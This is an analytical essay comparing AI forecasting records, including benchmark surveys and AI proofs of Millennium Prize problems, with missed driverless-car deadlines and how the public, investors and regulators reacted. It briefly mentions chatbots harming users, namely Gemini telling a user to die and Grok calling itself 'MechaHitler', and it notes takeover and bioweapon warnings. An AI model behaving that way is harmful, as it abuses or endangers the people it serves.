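The largest test began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that came about:

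| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

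The four results weren't independent, since a better language model tends to score higher on everything. However closely they were related, the chance of all four happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6 percent by the specialists'. If the results had been independent, multiplying the four probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the specialists. Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the better general forecasting record, were further off.

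A single bad showing on language models could be bad luck, and 2022 was an awkward year to be asked about them. So it helps that another group tried at the end of 2024, with two more years of evidence. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. They were the sort of people whom the driverless-car argument tells us to distrust. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025:

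| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
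| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent while the survey was open. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Respondents were shown a starting revenue figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the coming year about as accurately as those who expected them later.

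Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular panel of experts. In April 2026 it asked them to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software tasks that the best AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already close to the forecast with more than seven months to go.

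### Two famous problems

The panel's largest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve it. Their median estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

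AI solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems within about fourteen months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers that is also on the Clay list (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the check a day later.

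Some of the panel's low numbers reflected the Clay Institute's rules more than doubts about AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and several respondents thought this ruled out the early dates however capable AI became. Others said that solving such problems would take deep new concepts that language models couldn't produce.

Forecasters who had seen much more of what AI could do also expected progress to come later than it did. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each of which solved an open mathematical problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that the Riemann proof still came as a huge surprise six weeks later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction,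 as remarking that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Yudkowsky doesn't say which forecasters, and he has a point to make, but the forecast he describes was nine years too late for an event a week away, whereas the forecasts for self-driving cars were too early.

Even one executive with AI to sell made a forecast that was nearly right. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Clay problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half", which meant by July 2026. He was wrong about DeepMind, because OpenAI solved it first, but his date for AI was only two months too early. The president of the Clay Institute had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

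AI scores have also risen quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. The best AI scored 8 percent on the full set when Phan and colleagues published the exam in early 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent, with tools, in November 2026. This is weaker evidence about forecasts than the tournament or the panel, because a steep rise is a forecasting error only if somebody predicted a slower one.

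### What researchers expect

It is too early to judge AI researchers' main survey forecast, but the direction in which it has moved is informative. The 352 researchers who forecast driverless trucks in 2016 also gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. A similar survey in 2022 put the date at 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, put it at 2047. The date barely moved for six years and then came 13 years closer in one, just after ChatGPT appeared, whereas carmakers pushed back their dates for self-driving cars as those dates approached.

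These medians depend heavily on how the question is worded, though. The 2022 and 2023 surveys, run by AI Impacts, asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and also when they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the 2023 median for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the median for tasks. People who give such different answers to nearly the same question don't have a precise date in mind. No one has a track record of forecasting AGI either, because it has never arrived.

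Good forecasters still disagree widely about when AGI might arrive. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and estimated that this would happen in 2050 if it happens at all. Superforecasters said 2047. Lifland and colleagues think something at least as demanding could well arrive next year. Neither missed dates in one direction nor benchmark results can settle which of them is right.

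### Why software runs ahead and machines run behind

In the 2022 tournament, the same forecasters who expected too little of language models expected too much of green technology. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So the forecasters were too cautious about software and too hopeful about industrial plant, rather than cautious or excitable in general. A driverless taxi depends on both software and industrial plant.

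One reason for the difference is that a task with a checkable answer allows many attempts. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries, and the tries are independent. After 500 tries its chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

A mathematician can discard an AI system's failed attempts and publish the proof that works, so a system that is wrong nearly all the time can still produce famous mathematics. Mistakes in traffic can't be discarded. If a car has a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake on each drive, it has a 99.3 percent chance of making at least one in 500 drives, so it can't be left to drive alone even though it is right nearly all the time. People who judge AI by its typical answer will tend to underestimate the mathematical system and overestimate the car.

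A system can also practise quickly when its answers can be checked, as AlphaZero did at chess. Software spreads quickly once it works. A company can sell a new model to everyone on the day it is ready, whereas a robotaxi operator has to buy cars, build depots and get permits in each city. The revenue figures fit this explanation.

Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was slower than both the 2025 survey and *AI 2027* had forecast, even though the benchmark has automatic tests and is a favourite target of the laboratories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks are tidier than real work. RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback, while a research project may involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once, so a system can do well on the benchmark without being able to replace a researcher.

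In the tournament, individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat a formula that just continued the existing trend. Many of the questions favoured the formula because they concerned things that change slowly. But some of those who underestimated Cybench scores in 2025 had also overlooked the trend, judging that the test looked hard without checking how fast scores were rising.

### Warnings of harm

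Almost all the forecasts scored so far are about what AI can do or what people will pay for it. None of the tournament's resolved AI questions was about damage done by AI, and a correct forecast of AI's abilities doesn't show that harm will follow.

The 2025 survey came closer. It included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a rise from low to medium for cyberattacks, 65 percent for the same rise for models' ability to act on their own, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those odds imply about one and a half rises on average, so the respondents slightly underestimated the danger, even though they were pessimistic about the long run. The fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI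 dropped the category.

Amodei's forecasts about biological weapons have held up better than his forecast about code. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the steps that most people lack to carry out a large biological attack. In the March 2025 talk where he made the claim about code, he said Anthropic's models might that year reach ASL-3, a level in the company's own scale that he described as letting an unskilled person do what now takes something like a doctorate in virology. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their biological risk ratings by the end of 2025. That supports the timing of his warning, but the companies make these ratings themselves, and the ratings measure what a model might help someone do rather than whether an attack has happened.

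Other warnings have passed their dates without the predicted harm, or with less of it. Second Thoughts quotes a member of the *AI 2027* team acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information, with AI helping to spread it, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Plenty of AI-generated false information circulated in those two years, which have now passed, but the Forum had not specified how much damage would prove it right or wrong.

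Reassuring forecasts can also fail. *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. But in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample, but is unsure how much to blame the users who prompted it.

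That leaves only a handful of dated warnings that anyone can score, and most of those concern dangerous abilities. The most serious warnings, about takeover or extinction, either have no date or have one that hasn't come. Scoring the same people on nearer-term questions doesn't yet help to judge those warnings. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how much long-term risk they saw. However, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, so any such relationship would have been hard to detect. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

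## Whether missed dates cost driverless cars public, investor and regulator trust

Polls, valuations and permits give mixed evidence that missed dates reduced trust in driverless cars. Sceptics who bring up those dates often assume that people believed the companies' promises and stopped believing them once 2020 had passed. If that is what happened, AI researchers whose dates prove too early should expect something similar. But most Americans were afraid of driverless cars before any of the deadlines passed, and their fear mostly rose or fell at other times. Investors did lower their valuations of some companies for being late. Regulators reacted to crashes, and most severely to a company that didn't tell them everything about one.

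### Fear of riding in a driverless car

AAA, an American motorists' association, has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The table shows the results alongside the deadlines from the ten statements examined earlier and other events people may have heard about.

| Survey | Afraid | Since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | News of a Tesla driver's death while using Autopilot |
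| December 2017 | 63% | Sergey Brin's deadline passed, and two of Elon Musk's ran out that month |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg |
| Early 2019 | 71% | Waymo began a small paid service |
| January 2020 (new method) | About 60% | Chris Urmson's and GM's deadlines passed |
| Early 2021 | 54% | Baidu's, *Business Insider*'s and Musk's deadlines passed. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix |
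| January 2022 | 55% | Lyft's and Ford's deadlines passed |
| January 2023 | 68% | Argo AI closed. The government published its first counts of crashes involving automated driving features |
| January 2024 | 66% | A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its permits |
| January 2025 | 61% | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco. GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis |

AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports that 12 percent would trust the car and 28 percent were unsure, so the January 2020 figure is the remaining 60 percent. AAA changed its method that year and later advised against comparing its current results with any from before 2021. The drop from 71 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2022 therefore isn't evidence of growing trust. The useful comparisons are within 2016 to 2019 and within 2021 to 2025.

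Most U.S. drivers feared self-driving cars in the first survey, reported in Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). A year later, Gajanan's *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017) reported a slightly higher share. That share fell by 15 points during 2017, even though one deadline had passed and two more were about to. According to Fortune (2018), the drop meant that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car to take them for a ride.

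Fear rose by ten points within a few months of Herzberg's death in March 2018. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, linked the reversal to that crash and others, as AAA did. Automotive Fleet's *Crashes Shake Faith in Driverless Vehicles* (2018) found the steepest rise among millennials, from 49 to 64 percent. Herzberg's death, which led the national news, is a much likelier cause of the fear than Musk's promised drive from Los Angeles to New York, which had failed to take place a few months earlier, though the timing alone can't rule out the missed drive.

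The end of 2020 is a better test, because three of the ten deadlines ran out then and 2020 was the year in most of the headlines. Opinion hardly moved. The Denver Gazette's *Survey* (2021) reported in February 2021 that 54 percent of Americans were afraid and 32 percent unsure, roughly as in the previous year. AAA's *Consumer Skepticism Toward Autonomous Driving Features Justified* (2022) put the combined figure at 85 percent and said it had been steady for several years. There may have been some souring a little earlier, since Bellon (2020), in *Americans Becoming More Leery of Autonomous Technologies*, wrote in August 2020, more than four months before the deadline, that people were growing less comfortable with driverless transport.

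Many people may not have noticed that any deadline had passed. In the January 2022 survey, 12 percent of respondents thought they could already buy a self-driving car and 53 percent weren't sure. Only about a third knew that no such car was on sale, and the rest had little reason to feel let down by a delay.

### The jump in 2023

The largest rise in the newer surveys came between January 2022 and January 2023, from 55 to 68 percent. Chance can't explain it. The two polls had margins of error of 4 and 4.3 points, so the margin for the difference between them is:

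√(4² + 4.3²) ≈ 5.9 points

The rise was more than twice that. Over the same year, the share who said they trusted such cars fell from 15 to 9 percent, according to The Autopian (2023).

None of the ten deadlines fell in 2022. In Insurance-Canada.ca's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (2023), Greg Brannon of AAA said he had not expected such a dramatic change, but pointed to well-publicised crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the systems already on sale. Those crashes involved cars that need an attentive driver. If Brannon is right, people blamed driverless cars for the failures of driver assistance. That would be an easy mistake to make, since 22 percent of Americans expect a system with a name like Autopilot to drive without supervision.

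The public may also have reacted late to the missed dates. Argo AI closed in October 2022, after two years of missed deadlines, and newspapers ran long articles about the industry's failure. Someone who read those in the autumn could well have told AAA in January that they were afraid, though the articles gave more reason to doubt that the cars would arrive than to fear riding in them.

Crashes don't fully explain the fear either. Cruise's accident in October 2023 was the worst scandal any robotaxi company had been through, but fear didn't rise after it, standing at 66 percent in January 2024. Carey reports in *AAA* that AAA again blamed well-publicised incidents. An explanation that fits both a jump of 13 points and no rise explains little. By January 2025 the figure was 61 percent, InsideEVs reported. That fall of 7 points in two years is only just larger than the margin of error.

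AAA asks people about their fear of riding in a driverless car, so its results can't show whether they had heard any of the promised dates. Each survey also reaches different people, so the results can't show whether any one person's view changed after a deadline passed. A researcher could isolate the effect by reminding a random half of respondents about the missed dates and comparing their answers with the other half's. Without such an experiment, the surveys show only that fear rose sharply after a death and did not rise after the most common deadline.

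### Believing the date and trusting the car

Someone can expect driverless cars soon and still be frightened of them. In 2019, when 71 percent of drivers were afraid, 55 percent also believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, according to Insurance Journal. The polling company Gallup asked about both things before and after the missed dates. Gallup ran the first poll in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, and James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports the second:

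| | April 2018 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect driverless cars to be common within 5 years | 19% | 31% |
| Expect them to be common within 10 years | 53% | 65% |
| Think roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars | 28% | 19% |
| Think roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated cars | 47% | 58% |
| Would own or lease a driverless car | 19% | 19% |

The people who said "within five years" in 2018 were wrong. Many more Americans gave that answer in 2025, so the missed dates don't seem to have taught them to distrust early dates for driverless cars. Robotaxis were carrying passengers in several cities by then, and respondents could reasonably go by what they had seen or read about instead of the old promises. This suggests that a forecaster's early mistakes stop mattering much to the public once the product exists, but it doesn't show that people would have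 been as forgiving if no robotaxis had been running.

Confidence in the cars' safety fell from an already low level. The first poll followed a widely reported death, which should have made the 2025 result look better by comparison.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found a similar decline in drivers' comfort with robotaxis and with privately owned driverless cars. Comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over the same years, so the decline wasn't just a general turn against automation. Drivers came to prefer Level 2, in which the car steers but the driver keeps watch, and their most common worry at every level was a system malfunction. The survey covered only licensed drivers who knew something about automation, and they watched a video explaining the levels before giving their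 views, so they probably understood the question better than most people would.

Riding in a driverless car seems to make people more comfortable with the idea, though few have done it. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be in a driverless car, and 71 percent said not too comfortable or not at all. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40 percent of those who had taken a ride would be extremely or very comfortable, against 5 percent of those who hadn't. Some of that gap must come from who chooses to ride. Self-selection could explain all of it only if comfortable people were about nine times as likely as everyone else to have tried one (roughly 30 percent against 3 percent). That is possible, since curious people go first, but it seems more likely that an uneventful ride also calms some people.

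Even the number of riders is uncertain. Gallup put the share of people who had ridden in a driverless car at 10 percent in October 2025, and Pew found half that four months later. Batur and Pendyala estimated about 7 percent from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. The share who have ever ridden in one wouldn't halve in four months, so some respondents must have understood "driverless" differently, and small differences between polls deserve little weight.

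Living near driverless cars doesn't ensure trust in them either. The USC Schaeffer Center (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo has operated for years. Only 5 percent had used a driverless taxi service, and most doubted such services were safe, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). J.D. Power, a consumer research company, reported in June 2026 that people knew more about the technology but were hardly more comfortable with it. Their trust depended on what was at stake, with 54 percent having high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food but only 31 percent having high trust in one to transport children.

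Public enthusiasm for driverless cars has risen and fallen with no obvious connection to deadlines. The polling company YouGov found 35 percent of Americans enthusiastic in late 2024, when opinion was more favorable on several measures than in September 2023. The figure fell to 26 percent in March 2025 (YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 2025) and 25 percent that September (a separate YouGov poll, also titled *Driverless Cars*, 2025), then rose to 32 percent by May 2026 (YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 2026). No famous deadline passed in the winter of 2024–25, when enthusiasm fell steeply. The 35 percent may have been a little high, because YouGov's figures for men and women average about 32 percent.

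People can also become more willing to use a company's service while thinking less of the company. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined while the share who would consider riding with it was growing faster. People outside the United States are also wary of driverless cars. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most uneasy, at 73 percent, although robotaxis are much newer in Britain than in the United States.

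### Investors and the price of delay

Investors had more reason than the public to care about dates, because a profit that comes later is worth less today. If a company will be worth V in t years and investors want a return of r a year, they should now pay:

V / (1 + r)^t

If investors require a return of 15 percent a year, a five-year delay in profit halves what they will pay for a company, even if they all still believe the profit will come. A company's value may therefore fall after a missed date only because investors expect the profit later, even if they still believe the people who gave the date.

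The clearest case of a markdown for lateness is Waymo. In August 2018 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the company was worth $175 billion. Thirteen months later it cut the estimate by 40 percent, because the business was growing more slowly than it had expected and still depended on safety drivers. At 15 percent a year, a delay of about three years and eight months would justify a cut of that size. Actual investors were more cautious than the bank:

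| Date | Value of Waymo | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | $175 billion | Morgan Stanley's estimate |
| September 2019 | $105 billion | Morgan Stanley's estimate |
| March 2020 | About $30 billion | First sale of shares to outside investors |
| October 2024 | More than $45 billion | Sale of shares |
| February 2026 | $126 billion | Sale of shares |

Outside investors' valuation of Waymo has quadrupled since 2020, but it is still below Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate. Investors came back as the rides multiplied, so they were ready to restore any trust Waymo had lost through the delay.

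GM's Cruise unit became more valuable after it missed the launch date for its taxi service. Insurance Journal put Honda's and SoftBank's 2018 investments in Cruise at a combined $5 billion. Investors valued the unit at $19 billion in May 2019, two months before it postponed the launch, and at $30 billion in January 2021, when Microsoft and others bought shares. Between those two valuations, Cruise began testing cars without anyone at the wheel but offered no driverless rides to the public.

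SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, limited its risk by agreeing to pay $900 million at once and another $1.35 billion only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. Such a condition lets an investor back a project without believing its timetable. In March 2022 GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and put in the $1.35 billion itself.

Other companies lost much more. Investors valued Uber's self-driving unit at $7.25 billion in April 2019, but it was worth about $4 billion when Uber handed it to Aurora, Urmson's company, in December 2020. A pedestrian's death, a pandemic that reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides and the slow progress of the technology all contributed. Argo AI was worth over $7 billion in 2019. When it closed in 2022, Ford, one of its investors, wrote off $2.7 billion, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles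 at scale were still a long way off. Farley came close to admitting that missed dates had changed his mind, but the reason he gave was how far the technology still had to go. He thought Ford might be able to buy it from someone else when it was ready.

Investors pulled back from risky young companies of every kind in 2022 and 2023, so the slump in driverless car companies may not show that investors had lost patience with missed dates. Aurora's shares fell from about $10 when it joined the stock market in late 2021 to about $1.20 at the end of 2022. Venture capital worldwide also fell by more than a third in 2022 and by more than a third again in 2023, according to the data company Crunchbase. One reason was that the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than four percentage points during 2022. If investors had wanted a return of 10 percent a year from a company whose profits were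 ten years away, and now wanted 14 percent, the company would lose 30 percent of its value by the formula above, even if it hadn't missed any dates.

So interest rates explain part of Aurora's fall but far from all of it, and doubts about the technology presumably explain some of the rest. Those doubts didn't last. In May 2024 SoftBank, which had sold its share of Cruise two years earlier, led a $1.05 billion investment in Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software.

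### Tesla's shares and Musk's dates

Musk's record is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that missed dates destroy trust. Tesla's shares rose by more than 700 percent in 2020, the year for which he had promised a million robotaxis. But Tesla also delivered nearly half a million cars and made its first annual profit that year, so the share price alone doesn't show what investors thought of the robotaxis.

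Share-price moves on single days are better evidence of investors' trust. On July 11, 2024, after Bloomberg reported that Tesla would delay its robotaxi unveiling by two months, the shares fell by more than 8 percent. They fell by nearly 9 percent the day after the October unveiling, which many investors thought lacked detail. Investors who had written off all of Musk's dates would not have reacted to a two-month delay. By December the shares were at a record high, although the presidential election contributed a good deal to the rise.

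A person can rationally hold Tesla shares without believing Musk's dates. Some shareholders may take "next year" to mean "eventually". If robotaxis would make Tesla enormously valuable, even a modest chance of success at some unknown time is worth paying for.

Shareholders who felt misled got little help from the courts. American securities law protects statements about the future, such as target dates, if the company attaches meaningful warnings or if the person suing can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. In September 2024, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, dismissed a shareholder complaint over Tesla's claims about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. She found that many of the statements concerned future plans, and that the shareholders had not adequately shown that others were knowingly false.

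Customers have got further in court. Tesla argued in a separate case that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud." Rita Lin, another federal judge in California, let parts of that case go ahead in 2024, and in August 2025 she allowed certain Californian buyers of Full Self-Driving to sue as a group. The most important claim was that Tesla had told buyers since October 2016 that every new car had all the hardware it needed to drive itself. Because that statement described the cars as sold, a court can test it against their sensors. Lin also noted that Tesla had been unable to demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles, so Musk's missed trip to New York became evidence in the case.

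A crash has so far cost Tesla much more in court than any missed date. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay $243 million over a 2019 collision in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing by the road, and badly injured her boyfriend. The victims' lawyers also accused Tesla of withholding crash data, which their own expert recovered.

### What moved regulators

Governments were poorly placed to complain about missed dates because they had announced some themselves. Philip Hammond, then Britain's chancellor, said in November 2017 that fully driverless cars would be on the country's roads by 2021, and the transport department repeated the commitment in 2019. Britain missed that date, and later ministers spoke of 2025, then 2026, then the second half of 2027, with pilot taxi services from the spring of 2026.

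Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 despite the failures, after the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had spent more than three years working out the rules. The Act requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes it a crime for an operator to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously hurt. It also forbids companies to market a car as self-driving when it isn't, but it doesn't punish them for missing their target dates.

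The US Congress nearly acted much sooner. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would eventually have raised the limit on cars that did not meet safety standards written for human drivers from 2,500 to 100,000 a year for each manufacturer. A similar bill cleared a Senate committee that October and then stalled. Several Democratic senators thought it too weak on safety, and some also wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people into private arbitration. They objected before Herzberg's death, but her death made a compromise harder. The bill failed at the end of 2018, two years before the most famous deadline, so the disappointments of 2020 can't have been the cause.

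Regulators responded to Herzberg's death by acting against Uber. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed the company's test cars in 2016 but suspended them eight days after the crash. Waymo continued testing in the same suburbs. In June 2021 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began requiring companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or Level 2 systems. The agency wanted to identify safety problems, and companies' timetables played no part in the decision.

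California's treatment of Cruise in 2023 comes nearest to separating the effect of a crash from the effect of concealment, because the state responded to two accidents in very different ways:

- On August 10, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and injured its passenger. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise did.
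- On October 2 came the accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The car had stopped after hitting her, then tried to pull over with her underneath. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether.

The second accident was worse, and the department cited danger to the public as one of its reasons. The other was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that the company showed officials a video that ended at the first stop, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played them the whole video.

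Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video at several meetings with officials but had internet trouble, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. More than a hundred people at Cruise already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no plan to deceive them. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the commission, $1.5 million to the federal safety agency and, after admitting that it had filed a false report, a criminal fine of $500,000. These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that GM spent on the project. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, because it stopped the business in the city where the company had most of its customers.

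California might have suspended Cruise even if the company had described the dragging on the first morning. But the state's distrust was limited to Cruise. Waymo kept its permits throughout, and in March 2024 the commission let it expand its paid service to Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula. Regulators could tell the two companies apart because they had crash reports from both and met with them regularly. The public had much less information, and people answering AAA's question could only say how they felt about self-driving cars as a whole.

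This matters for AI because AI laboratories also hold most of the evidence about their own systems. An official who relies on a company for that evidence can tolerate a late product more easily than an incomplete accident report. Cruise was already several years late when the commission voted to let it expand.

California's case against Tesla was about how the company described cars already on sale, not the self-driving dates that Musk had been missing for years. In 2022 the Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which it said overstated what the cars could do. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had broken state law, and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in California for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its marketing there, and in February 2026 the department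 announced that it would not impose the suspension.

Federal policy has become more favourable to driverless cars since the deadlines passed. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed the crash-reporting rule and described driverless cars as a race with China. It also announced plans to propose changes in 2026 to standards that assume a human driver, such as the requirements for gear selectors and windscreen wipers. Early in 2026 members of the House took up a bill that would raise each manufacturer's limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year, close to the limit in a proposal that failed eight years earlier. Lawmakers were still willing to consider the idea despite the missed dates, and its supporters could now point to working robotaxis.

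States still restrict the cars when they misbehave, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's from the freeways.

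## Whether false alarms make people stop heeding warnings

Carmakers broke a promise when they missed their dates, while people who warn about AI risk raising a **false alarm**, a warning after which the harm doesn't occur. Someone can agree with the warnings and still want fewer dates attached to them, because people may heed only a limited number of alarms. Psychologists call the tendency to heed warnings less after false alarms the **cry-wolf effect**, and they have studied it mainly in warnings about tornadoes and icy roads. The effect appears in experiments but tends to be small, and researchers who have looked for it outside the laboratory disagree about whether it occurs there.

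### Marcus's "own goal"

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, an essay from early 2026, Gary Marcus accuses people who say that AGI is imminent of helping the companies they fear. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised the hype about language models for years, but he also wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

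Marcus argues that the "doomers", who wanted to slow AI down, said AGI was very near and so convinced investors and officials that a handful of companies were about to build something of enormous value. He calls this "essentially free publicity". In his account, the companies grew rich on it, and the White House came to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. Dario Amodei resisted letting the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in the loop, and Hegseth got a more permissive contract from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Marcus also writes that unrealistic melodrama drew attention away from existing harms, such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and he fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI arrives.

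The charge about publicity is plausible but hard to test. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive. The laboratories were already announcing their own early dates, and by the end of 2025 customers were paying three of them about $30 billion a year, presumably because the products were useful. Nobody knows how much smaller that figure would be if the doomers had kept quiet.

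It is also hard to reconcile with the fear about crying wolf. If officials wanted the technology so badly that they tried to take it by force, they can't have stopped listening. They seem to have believed that AI would be powerful but ignored the claim that it would be dangerous, which is a different failure of persuasion from losing people's attention through false alarms.

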